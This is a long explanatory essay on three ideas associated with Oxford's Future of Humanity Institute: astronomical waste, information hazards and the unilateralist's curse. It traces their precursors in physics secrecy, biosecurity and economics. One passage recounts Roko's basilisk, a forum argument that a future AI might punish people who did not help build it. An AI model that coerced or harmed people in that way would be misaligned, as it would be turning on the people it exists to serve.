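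An astronomical payoff therefore requires what Thorstad calls the time of perils, a period of high risk now followed by a very long period of very low risk. For even a 1% chance of surviving a billion years, the risk would have to average less than one in two million per century. Bostrom's comparison with ten million years of delay tacitly assumes such a future, since he speaks of the probability that colonization eventually happens as if little would threaten it afterwards.

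People who accept the argument can reply that the risk might well fall that far. A single accident could hardly destroy every settlement if they were many light years apart, and a civilization that had survived the arrival of its most dangerous technologies might have little left to fear. They do not have to be sure of this. If there is a one in ten chance that the danger is temporary, the expected size of the future falls by a factor of ten, which hardly matters when the starting figure is 10⁴⁵ lives. The reply fails if the probability is extremely small, because the case would then rest on a tiny chance of a huge benefit. Even so, Thorstad has shifted the burden of proof to people who think the present century is very dangerous, who have to explain why later ones will be safe.

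The second challenge accepts that the long-term future matters most. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who also worked at FHI, published *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument* in May 2013. He argued that people who care about the far future need not focus only on existential risk, because they might also make small but lasting improvements, which he called trajectory changes. If better institutions or values made every future life 1% better, the gain would equal that from cutting existential risk by one percentage point. Ordinary good works might have such effects too. The usual reply is that most small improvements fade, whereas extinction is permanent. Beckstead's adjustment seems logically right, but its practical importance depends on whether anyone can identify an improvement that would last for millions of years.

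Torres has questioned whether colonization would be good at all, arguing that a humanity spread across space might end up in endless conflict and suffering. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who had been worrying about delays to colonization for as long as Bostrom had, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this picture is largely flawed, and that such scepticism might leave flourishing in space "delayed or prevented".

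### Ćirković's twin paper

On 1 February 2002, Mark Walker invited members of the Extropians mailing list to an online symposium on "practical cosmology", the role of intelligence in the evolution of the universe (Walker 2002, *A Call for Papers*). Walker was a philosopher in Toronto who edited the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. One of his sample questions was "How many sentient beings can the universe support?" When the symposium opened on 1 June, his announcement, *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (2002), listed its first two papers, Ćirković's on cosmological forecasting and Bostrom's on astronomical waste. Two weeks later Walker had put six papers online. At least three of the other four were about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens.

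Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, tried to show that astronomy could matter to policy. He assumed that an advanced civilization would want to maximize its total number of observer-moments, the brief stretches of conscious experience that make up each life. He then imagined astronomers who see no reason to hurry because they believe their universe will let them survive forever. They then discover, much as human astronomers recently had, that its expansion is accelerating. This means that distant galaxies will pass permanently out of reach, the supply of usable energy is limited, and they should start colonizing early.

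Ćirković estimated the loss from the energy that stars radiate away. Given a physical limit on how much information a given amount of energy can process, the supercluster's light could support about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits of computation per century. He assumed that a civilization could use a tenth of this and, following the physicist Freeman Dyson, that a human being amounts to about 10²³ bits. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of the paper, gives the result as about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives per century.

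| Estimate | What it assumes | Lives lost per century of delay | Lives lost per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ćirković | Computing near the physical limit | 5 × 10⁴⁶ | About 10³⁷ |
| Bostrom, simulated minds | Computers around every star | 10³⁸ | 10²⁹ |
| Bostrom, biological humans | 10¹⁰ people per star | 10²³ | Over 10¹³ |

Bostrom cites Ćirković's paper in his first footnote. He thought the estimate was unsuitable as a lower bound because no known technology comes close to using energy so efficiently. He used the count of stars and computers instead.

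Ćirković and Bostrom differed more in their conclusions. Ćirković had read Bostrom on existential risk, and in the longer version he wrote a risk function into his formula. He used it to strengthen the case for colonizing quickly, arguing that delay wastes resources and also prolongs the time humanity is confined to one planet, where it is easier to destroy. He warned that an "overly conservative approach" might cost humanity a substantial fraction of all its possible observer-moments. By Bostrom's reasoning, the warning is mistaken for any likely delay, since a century is only a ten-millionth of a billion years. Ćirković never asked whether hurrying might itself raise the risk. Only Bostrom made that comparison, and only he gave the explicit moral argument and the person-affecting variant. His paper lacks Ćirković's link to the accelerating universe, which explains why the resources are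 finite.

The papers do not count as independent discoveries. Ćirković thanks Bostrom for discussions, borrows the concept of observer-moments from him and cites a cosmology paper they had written together in 2000. Bostrom also thanks Ćirković. Both drew on the same circle, since Ćirković thanks Bradbury, whose figure Bostrom used. In March 2001 Bradbury had already asked the economist Robin Hanson on the Extropians list how to weigh a lot of thinking now against somewhat more thinking later.

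Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, pointed out on 10 June that Bostrom's results assumed nobody else occupied the supercluster. Bostrom, still signing from Yale, answered the next day that the supercluster was enough to make his point, and that he did not want to rely on more distant regions that some people thought aliens had probably colonized. The same defence appears in a footnote in *Utilitas*.

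### From delay to extinction

Bostrom named the paper after the opportunity lost each year by not colonizing space, but concluded that readers should not worry about this loss. Readers soon conflated the title with the conclusion. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on an investor's blog, summarized the paper as an argument for devoting philanthropy mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. As the EA Forum entry documents, writers then began to use the phrase for extinction. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who later worked with FHI, wrote of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and in 2019 Siebe Rozendal called extinction an "astronomical waste" without further explanation. LessWrong's entry *astronomical waste* keeps the older sense.

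Bostrom contributed to the change in his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, where he no longer counted lives lost per second of delay but the total lives at stake. He put these at 10¹⁶ or more if a billion people lived on Earth at a time for another billion years, and vastly more with space settlement and simulated minds. In 2015 he gave a talk called "Astronomical stakes", and the EA Forum entry suggests using that name for the loss from extinction and keeping "waste" for delay. The distinction is useful because someone who quotes 10²⁹ lives per second as the loss from delay seems to be arguing for rushing ahead, unless they add that the same reasoning favours waiting ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

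### What the institute could have added

The paper predates FHI, so only its uptake could have depended on the institute. Its uptake in academic journals was modest. By July 2024, the paper's page at Cambridge University Press listed 102 citing works, about five a year. The argument had more influence on blogs and among effective altruists, probably with FHI's help. Bostrom wrote the 2013 version at the institute, Beckstead and Shulman both had ties to it, and Ord, an FHI researcher, helped start effective altruism. But the paper was free online, and a stock-market blogger was recommending it in 2007, when FHI had only a few researchers. Without the institute, the same readers would probably have found the argument somewhat later, and fewer philosophers would have taken it up.

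Without Bostrom, somebody in the same circle would very likely still have worked out how much delay would lose. Walker was asking how many beings the universe could support, Bradbury had the computing figure, and Ćirković had an estimate, though he would have lacked the ideas he took from Bostrom. The step from there to prioritizing safety was less obvious. Parfit and Sagan had weighed extinction against wars that leave survivors, but not against delay. Ćirković had the loss from delay and the risk of extinction in a single formula and still considered caution the danger. Christiano's 2013 calculation reaches Bostrom's result from the age of the universe, but he called his post "Astronomical waste", so he was clearly building on the paper. If Bostrom had not compared delay with extinction in 2002, probably nobody would have done so until people began to argue about how fast to develop AI,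 perhaps ten years later.

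## Information hazards

Information hazards is the first of the five concepts that Bostrom worked out at FHI itself. An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Bostrom gave this definition in *Information Hazards*, a draft on his website (Bostrom 2009), and the journal version followed two years later (Bostrom 2011).

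Bostrom's definition covers only true information. He left out lies and mistakes because many of the ways they do harm are obvious. He also left out orders, such as a dictator shouting "Invade that country!" Telling the police where a criminal is hiding does not count either, because the harm to the criminal is justified, although Bostrom admits that it is a hazard from the criminal's point of view.

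### How the harm travels and what it does

Bostrom first classified the hazards by how the harmful information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the code to a burglar alarm. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person can fill in the details. When one country shows that an atomic bomb works, others learn that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Anyone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a newspaper that reports which bicycle lock thieves open fastest narrows that search, even if every locksmith already knew.

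The other three modes depend less on content. A template hazard arises when people copy a bad example, often without noticing, as a child may pick up a parent's temper. In a signalling hazard, sending the message reveals something about the sender. In an example relevant to his own field, Bostrom suggests that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks, and the subject then loses its best researchers. An evocation hazard comes from how something is described. A graphic account of a road accident can distress a reader who would stay calm reading a one-line notice.

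He then classified the same hazards again by the harm they do, in about thirty categories. This is a selection, mostly with his own examples:

| Kind of hazard | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Somebody hostile becomes stronger | A burglar learns when the family will be home |
| Commitment | Knowledge makes a threat less credible | Two drivers race towards each other to see who swerves, and the one in a blindfold wins because he cannot tell when to swerve |
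| Information asymmetry | One side of a deal knows more, so the other side holds back | Buyers suspect every used car of being a bad one and offer too little for the good ones |
| Norm | True news changes what people expect of each other | People who learn that bribery is common stop playing by the rules |
| Biasing | An irrelevant fact distorts a judgement | People who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher guesses for how many countries Africa has |
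| Spoiler | Somebody loses the pleasure of not knowing | Bostrom's grandfather dropped hints about football results before his father could watch the repeat |
| Information-burying | Useless material hides what matters | Lawyers bury an incriminating document in a mountain of paper |
| Development | Progress in a field gives people dangerous abilities | Basic research in physics laid the foundations for the atomic bomb |

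In one of his less intuitive cases, hundreds of fans driving to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a two-thirds chance of remembering the right turn. If the first two cars both turn right, the third driver should follow them even if she remembers left, because two people's memories outweigh one, and so should everyone behind her. There is a one in nine chance that the first two are both wrong, in which case everybody gets lost and the festival is cancelled. In thick fog, when nobody can see the car ahead, about two-thirds of the fans would arrive and the festival would go ahead, so the group can do better with less information.

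His longest argument concerns military research by a country that is far ahead of its rivals but can keep secrets for only about one generation of weapons. If the country invents faster, its rivals copy faster, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner while the gap between them stays the same. The country may be safer if it advances only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead.

### What the classification can decide

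Bostrom expressly did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, so nobody can use his categories to settle whether to publish a particular result. Classifying a genome sequence as a "data hazard" does not show how many people could misuse it, how many would use it to make vaccines, or whether someone else will soon publish it.

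The categories do help people choose a remedy once they have judged a harm serious. If the harm arises because one side of a deal knows more than the other, more information may fix it. If it comes from a vivid presentation, a drier one will be enough. Suppressing an idea to keep attention off it can make things worse, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He thought the best response in many cases would be to do nothing.

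### Scientists kept secrets long before

In 1939, physicists had to decide whether to publish potentially dangerous results. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had already assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When news of nuclear fission spread early that year, he urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold results relevant to a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and the plan collapsed. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organized a more successful scheme, in which journal editors sent sensitive papers to a committee and delayed those the committee thought dangerous.

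The silence had a drawback that fits Bostrom's warning about suppression. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British specialists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly inferred that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Allied project, so his letter may have made little difference. Bostrom mentions Szilard in a footnote as proof that physicists could have seen the danger as early as 1933.

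The US Congress turned this voluntary restraint into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which classed nearly all information about making atomic weapons and fissionable material as "restricted data", whoever discovered it. Lawyers came to call this information "born secret", because it is classified without any official having to act. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author had worked from unclassified sources. It dropped the case once similar material had appeared elsewhere. The government had feared that someone would collect scattered public facts in one place, a risk Bostrom would later call an attention hazard.

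Biologists came to the problem later. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a far deadlier strain of mousepox. Bostrom discussed the case in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He was troubled that the work had been published openly, and he found it hard to see how anyone could contain the results of open biotechnology research, however dangerous. So he already had the central worry, and an example that specialists still use, when he was at Yale, before FHI existed.

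A committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, responded in 2004 with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report listed types of experiment that should be reviewed before anyone carried them out or published them, and relied mainly on scientists to police themselves. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on "dual-use" research, which can be used for good or harm. In late 2011 the board asked two teams to leave details out of papers on bird flu. It withdrew the request after reviewing revised versions in spring 2012, and both papers were published in full that year.

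These bodies had procedures, experts and a vocabulary before Bostrom finished his classification, and he did not draw on them much. His 2011 paper cites neither the mousepox paper nor the Fink report.

### Hirshleifer's forecast

The economist Jack Hirshleifer had shown in 1971 that true information can hurt everybody even when nobody misuses it. For example, suppose Ann and Ben are farmers. In a dry year Ann harvests 100 sacks of grain and Ben harvests none, and in a wet year the reverse happens. The two kinds of year are equally likely. Each farmer's satisfaction from grain is the square root of the number of sacks they have, so each extra sack matters less than the one before.

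If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each is sure of 50 sacks, which gives a satisfaction of √50, or about 7.1. Without the agreement, each has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, which gives an average satisfaction of half of √100, or 5, the same as a guaranteed 25 sacks.

Now suppose that somebody publishes a perfect weather forecast before the farmers sign. Whoever is going to have 100 sacks has no reason to share, so the deal falls through. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer therefore faces a gamble that they value the same as a sure 25 sacks, instead of a sure 50. The forecast adds no grain and leaves each of them worse off by the equivalent of 25 sacks, so both would have voted to ban it.

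A forecast that arrived after the farmers had signed their insurance contracts would do no harm. If they could plant different crops in response to an earlier one, the extra grain might be worth more than the lost insurance. Hirshleifer also pointed out that a trader who got such a forecast early could make a great deal of money from it, so people may spend too much on information that creates nothing for society.

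Bostrom's "unveiling hazard" describes the same effect. He wrote that insurance can collapse when all sides share the same information, because the lucky no longer subsidize the unlucky. He made a similar argument about politics: rich people may support a welfare system partly because they or their grandchildren might need it, and that support could weaken if they knew for certain that they never would. He cited the philosopher Gregory Kavka for a similar point but did not cite Jack Hirshleifer. The Hirshleifer in his references is David, for a paper on fads. Bostrom may well have independently rediscovered, forty years later, what economists already called the Hirshleifer effect.

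### What was new

Secrecy about weapons and the economics of harmful information were both old by 2011. Bostrom drew openly on Thomas Schelling's work on threats, George Akerlof's on used cars and Roger Shattuck's book on forbidden knowledge, and his 2009 draft opens with a line from Ecclesiastes about knowledge increasing sorrow. He added the term "information hazard" and a category broad enough to include bomb designs, used-car markets and football scores, which nobody seems to have grouped together before.

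The rationalist forums come closest to an exception. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI might have reason to punish people who had imagined it but not helped build it, so hearing the argument could put someone at risk. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong users came to call any information that endangers the people who hear it a "basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Users broadly rejected Roko's argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post, which led far more people to read about it.

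The forum was therefore treating some ideas as dangerous to know before 2011, but this is poor evidence of independent discovery. Bostrom's draft had been online since 2009, and Roko's argument was partly a garbled version of ideas he had discussed with an FHI researcher. The term "basilisk" was also narrower than "information hazard", covering harm to the reader but not harm the reader might do to others. Influence ran the other way too, since Bostrom cites Yudkowsky for the point that people who learn about biases may use the knowledge only to explain away objections.

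An undated LessWrong post, *Information Hazards*, referred readers to Bostrom's article soon after he put it online. The site's wiki entry dates from June 2012 and credits him with the term, as the revision history in Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* (2012) shows. Later editors changed the meaning slightly, so that "hazard" in the current entry refers to the information itself rather than the risk, as Bostrom used it. This makes it easier to speak of "an infohazard" as something to keep secret.

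### A minor journal and a popular word

Academic prestige cannot explain the spread of the term. Bostrom published the paper in *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, an Addleton Academic Publishers journal that few philosophers would have counted among the leading ones. Most readers probably found it on his own website or through people who already followed him. The journal's reputation has since become much worse. In 2024 philosophers in Kraków reported that it and two other Addleton journals had reached the top ten of a large citation ranking for philosophy, helped by papers that cited one another heavily and looked machine-made. Their findings concern recent issues and do not show how the journal treated submissions in 2011.

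Effective altruists and rationalists were the first to take up the concept. Many in both groups already knew it when Convergence Analysis published *What are information hazards?*, a post meant to correct common misconceptions. They used the name far more than Bostrom's classification. Bradshaw (2020) observed in *Information hazards* that everyone who looks into the subject seems to end up making a new typology, since Bostrom's has about thirty categories and still leaves some cases out.

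The term reached biology through FHI. Gregory Lewis and four co-authors, three of them also from the institute, published *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2019. They argued that biosecurity rules focused on dangerous materials, such as stored pathogens, and were badly suited to dangerous knowledge. Their cases included mousepox and the bird flu papers. They recommended that scientists assess the hazard before starting work, consider how much a result would help well-meaning and malicious people, and disclose it in the way that gives the well-meaning the greatest advantage. This goes well beyond Bostrom, who had left policy for a companion paper he hoped to write. In his final report on the institute, Sandberg presents the 2019 paper as an application of the institute's theoretical work.

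Researchers at the AI company DeepMind made "information hazards" one of six areas of risk in a 2021 survey of the harms of language models. They used the term mainly for the risk that a model might reveal or correctly infer private facts about people. This fits Bostrom's definition but is far from what biosecurity specialists mean by the term.

The older meaning returned in October 2025, when *Science* published work by Microsoft researchers and others on a weakness in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The researchers described the weakness in general terms and helped to repair it. They gave the sensitive details to a non-profit organization that decides who may see them, and presented this tiered access as a way of managing an information hazard. Officials have mostly kept their own terms, and the US government's 2024 policy on pathogen research still used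 "dual use research of concern".

### Does the word license secrecy?

Critics of the term worry that it makes concealment sound responsible. During the Roko affair, some LessWrong users complained that unless a nearly watertight argument was required, the danger of making AI go wrong could excuse almost any censorship. Claims that a result is too dangerous to share are also hard to test, because the person making them can withhold the evidence for the same reason.

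Bostrom's broad use of the term adds to the problem. A company that hides an embarrassing defect faces an "embarrassment hazard", and a firm with a trade secret faces an "intellectual property hazard". Both labels are accurate, but neither gives anyone else a reason to help keep the secret. Anyone who uses the term to defend secrecy still has to say who would be harmed, how badly, and why that harm outweighs the public's interest in knowing.

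Bostrom himself noted that policies of restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that insiders value secrets as a source of status and power. Kantrowitz argued that, at least in peacetime, a country would be militarily stronger if it adopted openness even when its rivals did not. Bostrom did not endorse this, but he suggested that the strongest argument for complete freedom of inquiry might itself be an information hazard: once people allow convenient exceptions to honesty, the norm of telling the truth may give way.

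As evidence for secrecy, Bostrom cites a study of the US central bank's interest-rate committee, which found that members dissented less, and seemed to debate less well, after the bank began to publish full transcripts. Critics reply that the historical record favours openness. A commenter on LessWrong cited Galileo and contraception as examples of supposedly dangerous knowledge that turned out to be harmless. The comparison is weaker for weapons, because the authorities who silenced Galileo were protecting a doctrine, while Szilard was afraid of an explosion. Tiered access, as in the *Science* paper, addresses the complaint about trust better than blanket secrecy or openness, since qualified outsiders can check the claim without the details becoming public. It works only if somebody independent chooses who gets access. It also does not settle what one scientist should do when colleagues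 disagree about publishing, which became the subject of another FHI paper.

### With and without the institute

Bostrom was already worried about open publication in 2002, and he didn't need a laboratory to classify information hazards, so he might well have written "Information Hazards" elsewhere. FHI probably made the paper broader, since he thanks at least five people connected with the institute, from philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and economics. FHI's larger contribution came afterwards, through the biosecurity team that Lewis belonged to. Without that team, biologists would probably have kept discussing the same cases under the term "dual-use research", with little practical loss.

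If Bostrom had not worked on the subject, physicists, biologists and economists would each have kept their own terms, and online forums would have had "basilisk" and "dangerous knowledge". Somebody might have combined these ideas once language models could output both private data and laboratory advice, because the companies running them need one policy for both. This would have happened around 2021, a decade or so after Bostrom's draft.

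## The unilateralist's curse

If scientists disagree about publishing a dangerous result and any one of them can publish it, the result comes out as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it should. The same thing happens whenever any one of several people can do something that affects everybody. They will do it more often than they should, even if they all want what is best for the world.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect. Thomas Douglas is an Oxford philosopher. In the paper's first example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help other people develop defences or build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and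 soon the details are widely known.

### The model

Suppose that N agents are each considering the same initiative. Its true value V counts everyone's good and is the same whoever acts, but nobody knows it. Each agent's estimate equals V plus an independent random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. An agent acts if their estimate is above zero. The initiative goes ahead if at least one agent acts, and further acts change nothing.

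Let F(x) be the probability that an error is x or less. If the initiative is harmful, V is negative, and an agent holds back as long as the error is no bigger than −V. The probability of that is F(−V). The errors are independent, so all N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N, and the chance that somebody acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the harm is about as large as a typical mistake. F(1) is 0.841, so a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that nobody acts is 0.841⁵, or 0.42, so the harmful initiative happens 58% of the time. With ten agents, it happens 82% of the time. (Bostrom and colleagues put the 50% mark at four agents, where the exact figure is 49.9%.) As the group grows, the chance that the harmful initiative happens approaches 100%, unless there is a limit to how wrong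 anyone can be.

By contrast, if an initiative is good, with V at +1, all five agents fail to act only about once in ten thousand times. The group is therefore biased towards action, although none of its members is.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives several historical cases, of uneven quality. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt, reportedly expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. One person's optimism was enough to cause the damage, but the paper does not name anyone who had considered the idea and decided against it, so it is hard to tell whether this was a case of the curse or just carelessness.

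The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a better fit. In 1939 he realized that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he told nobody, assuming correctly that other scientists could make the same discovery. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's bomb project, though historians usually give more weight to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Birmingham in 1940.

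### Lifting the curse

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity as the remedy. People who are acting for the common good and could act alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone followed the principle. The name is a little misleading, since one way of following the principle requires no deference to anyone.

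The simplest remedy is for the agents to share their data and reasoning, which tends to cancel out their errors. But they may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing information is itself the disputed act, as it was for the HIV scientists. People also go on disagreeing after hearing all the same facts.

An agent who cannot talk to the others can still correct for the curse. Her decision matters only if everyone else holds back, because otherwise the initiative will happen anyway. In that case, their estimates were probably low and hers is probably too high. She should therefore assume that hers is the most favourable estimate in the group, and act only if the initiative still looks good. This raises the estimated value she should require before acting. If the values of initiatives follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for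 two agents and 1 for four, compared with zero for an agent on her own. To work it out, she has to know roughly how many others there are and how reliable they are, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg doubt that real people can often do this.

The last remedy changes who decides but not what anyone believes. The paper's slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought." Any rule that gives the decision to one person would work, even a rule that only the tallest may act, though the paper concedes that nobody would accept it. More realistically, people can defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among everyone able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go and abide by that. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines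 in February 1975.

The table applies these rules to five agents with the same errors as before.

| Rule | Harmful initiative (V = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V = +1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent acts on their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One agent decides for everybody | 16% | 16% |
| Each agent acts only above the best threshold, about 1.14 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
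| The agents pool their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 1% |

Raising the threshold for acting removes most of the danger without any communication between the agents. A vote does better still, but someone has to decide who takes part. Two of the three agents able to act might favour it while millions of people who would be affected oppose it. Restricting the vote to those able to act can also bias it, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means. On the other hand, a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open.

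In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add a difficulty specific to secrets. Outsiders cannot judge whether to release a piece of knowledge unless somebody tells them what it is, and telling them releases it. They suggest that the experts instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew.

### Oil leases, juries and firms

Most of the mathematics behind the unilateralist's curse was decades old. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, tried to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Each company estimated how much oil lay under a tract, and the highest bidder was usually the one that had overestimated the most. The engineers advised companies to bid less as the number of competitors rose. Economists now call the problem the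 winner's curse and the remedy bid shading.

Bostrom and colleagues present the unilateralist's curse as a moral counterpart of the winner's curse. In both cases, the person with the highest estimate determines the outcome, but a bidder who overestimates bears the loss, while a unilateralist's mistake affects everyone.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also compares the curse with the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. With eleven agents and V = −1, a majority would approve the harmful initiative only 0.4% of the time. If any one of them can act alone on the same information, it goes ahead 85% of the time.

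The closest precursor comes from the economics of organizations. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a 1984 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz asked how the arrangement of decision-makers affects the mistakes an economy makes. In what they called a polyarchy, two firms judge projects separately, and a project that one firm rejects goes to the other, which may accept it. In a hierarchy, a project must be approved by two bureaus in turn. If a single judge approves a given project with probability p, the polyarchy approves it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p².

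The first expression, 1 − (1 − p)², is the unilateralist's curse for two agents. An agent in the 2016 model approves a project with probability p = 1 − F(−V), so the expression equals 1 − F(−V)².

| | Sah and Stiglitz | Bostrom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Either of two firms | Any of N agents |
| Why they go wrong | Each firm judges projects imperfectly | Each agent sees the true value plus a random error |
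| Chance that someone acts | 1 − (1 − p)² | 1 − F(−V)^N |
| Reverse case | Two bureaus must both approve | Any one agent can block |
| Adjusting one's own standard | Judges set rational standards for the system they are in | Agents raise their thresholds |

Sah and Stiglitz added committees, the equivalent of the majority vote, two years after the article. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they worked out the best size for each kind of organization and how much agreement a committee should require.

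The economists, unlike the philosophers, also asked when it is better to let either party act alone. A polyarchy accepts more bad projects than a hierarchy, but also more good ones. If judges make mistakes equally often in both directions, as they do in the worked example, the polyarchy does better whenever the good projects would gain more in total than the bad ones would lose. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchy were more plausible. This makes sense for new products, where a failure costs one firm its investment, but not for an airborne HIV, where the possible loss is so large that the same condition favours requiring both parties to agree. The economic model therefore already contained an argument for caution about dangerous technology, though Sah and Stiglitz did not use it for that.

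The 2016 paper covers any number of agents, ties the chance of a mistake to how harmful the initiative is, and gives advice to individuals who belong to no common organization, whereas Sah and Stiglitz compared whole systems. The philosophers cite Richard Thaler's 1988 survey of the winner's curse, a 1984 article on it by James Cox and Mark Isaac, Condorcet, and two modern papers on his theorem. They do not cite Sah and Stiglitz or the three oil engineers, so they probably rediscovered the polyarchy result without knowing it.

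### From draft to journal

The three were working on the paper more than three years before the journal published it. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at FHI, listed it as "in preparation" in his five-page addendum to it, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012). He proved that if identical agents who cannot communicate adopt the best strategy they could all share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. He also thought it plausible that they would do even better if they could take different roles, as they do under the tallest-decides rule.

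The Oxford Martin School dates the working paper 1 January 2013, which is probably a placeholder for the year. The journal *Social Epistemology* received the manuscript on 21 November 2014 and published it online on 26 January 2016. No earlier forum discussion under this name is known, and the later forum posts respond to the paper.

### Do people reason this badly?

The curse affects only agents who act on their first estimate. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* criticizes informal discussions for often leaving this out. It adapts a 1998 model of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Five scientists each get a sign, correct 75% of the time, that publishing a paper would be good or bad. Suppose each plans to publish if her sign is good. A scientist who sees a good sign then affects the outcome only if the other four saw bad ones. In that case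 the chance that publishing is good is under 4%, so she should keep quiet. But if everyone reasons this way and keeps quiet whatever they see, their silence reveals nothing, and she should act on her own sign after all.

The scientists can escape this circle by publishing only some of the time. If there are fifteen of them, each should publish on a good sign about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, instead of 99% if they all act on their first impression, and a useful one stays unpublished about 18% of the time. Rationality therefore helps a good deal but falls well short of solving the problem. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and the post also recommends collaboration.

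The evidence on whether people make the adjustment is mixed. The same post cites a 2003 study by Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues, who found that oil companies bid quite rationally in US government auctions. People do worse in the laboratory. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a theoretical paper on players who neglect what other people's choices reveal, compares several predictions with bids that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman collected for a 1994 study. In the design that produces a winner's curse, people bid 3.78 on average when the rational bid was about 3. In a second design, where the same neglect makes people bid too low, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1. Where the neglect made no difference, they bid 2.03, close to the rational 2.

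These are tests of auctions, so they bear on the unilateralist's curse only by analogy. Still, a scientist with one dangerous result is more like a bidder in a laboratory experiment than an oil company that has been through hundreds of auctions and lost money on some.

### Shared mistakes

The formula also assumes independent errors, but experts who have read the same journals and trained in the same departments tend to make the same mistakes. If all the errors were identical, the chance that at least one of ten agents goes ahead would be 16%, the same as for a single agent. If half the variance of each error is common to everybody, the chance in the worked example falls from 58% to about 41% with five agents, and from 82% to about 54% with ten.

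Shared error also weakens the remedies, because averaging cannot remove it. Under the same assumption, five agents who pool their estimates would approve the harmful initiative about 10% of the time instead of 1%. Bostrom and colleagues mention non-independent information in a footnote to their draft and say that allowing for it would require a far more complex model.

### Dissenters and vetoes

A principle of conformity makes many people think first of Galileo. The 2013 draft admits that its principle could be taken to mean that he should have obeyed the Church, and calls this "embarrassing". The published version leaves Galileo out but keeps the general worry, saying it is not at all clear that the principle would have done more good than harm if tested against history. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as a concession that history does not support the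 principle.

The journal version contains two replies. Successful rebels may simply be easier to remember than failed ones. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. The draft contains a third reply, that humanity may have been lucky because it in effect made one long bet on science that paid off.

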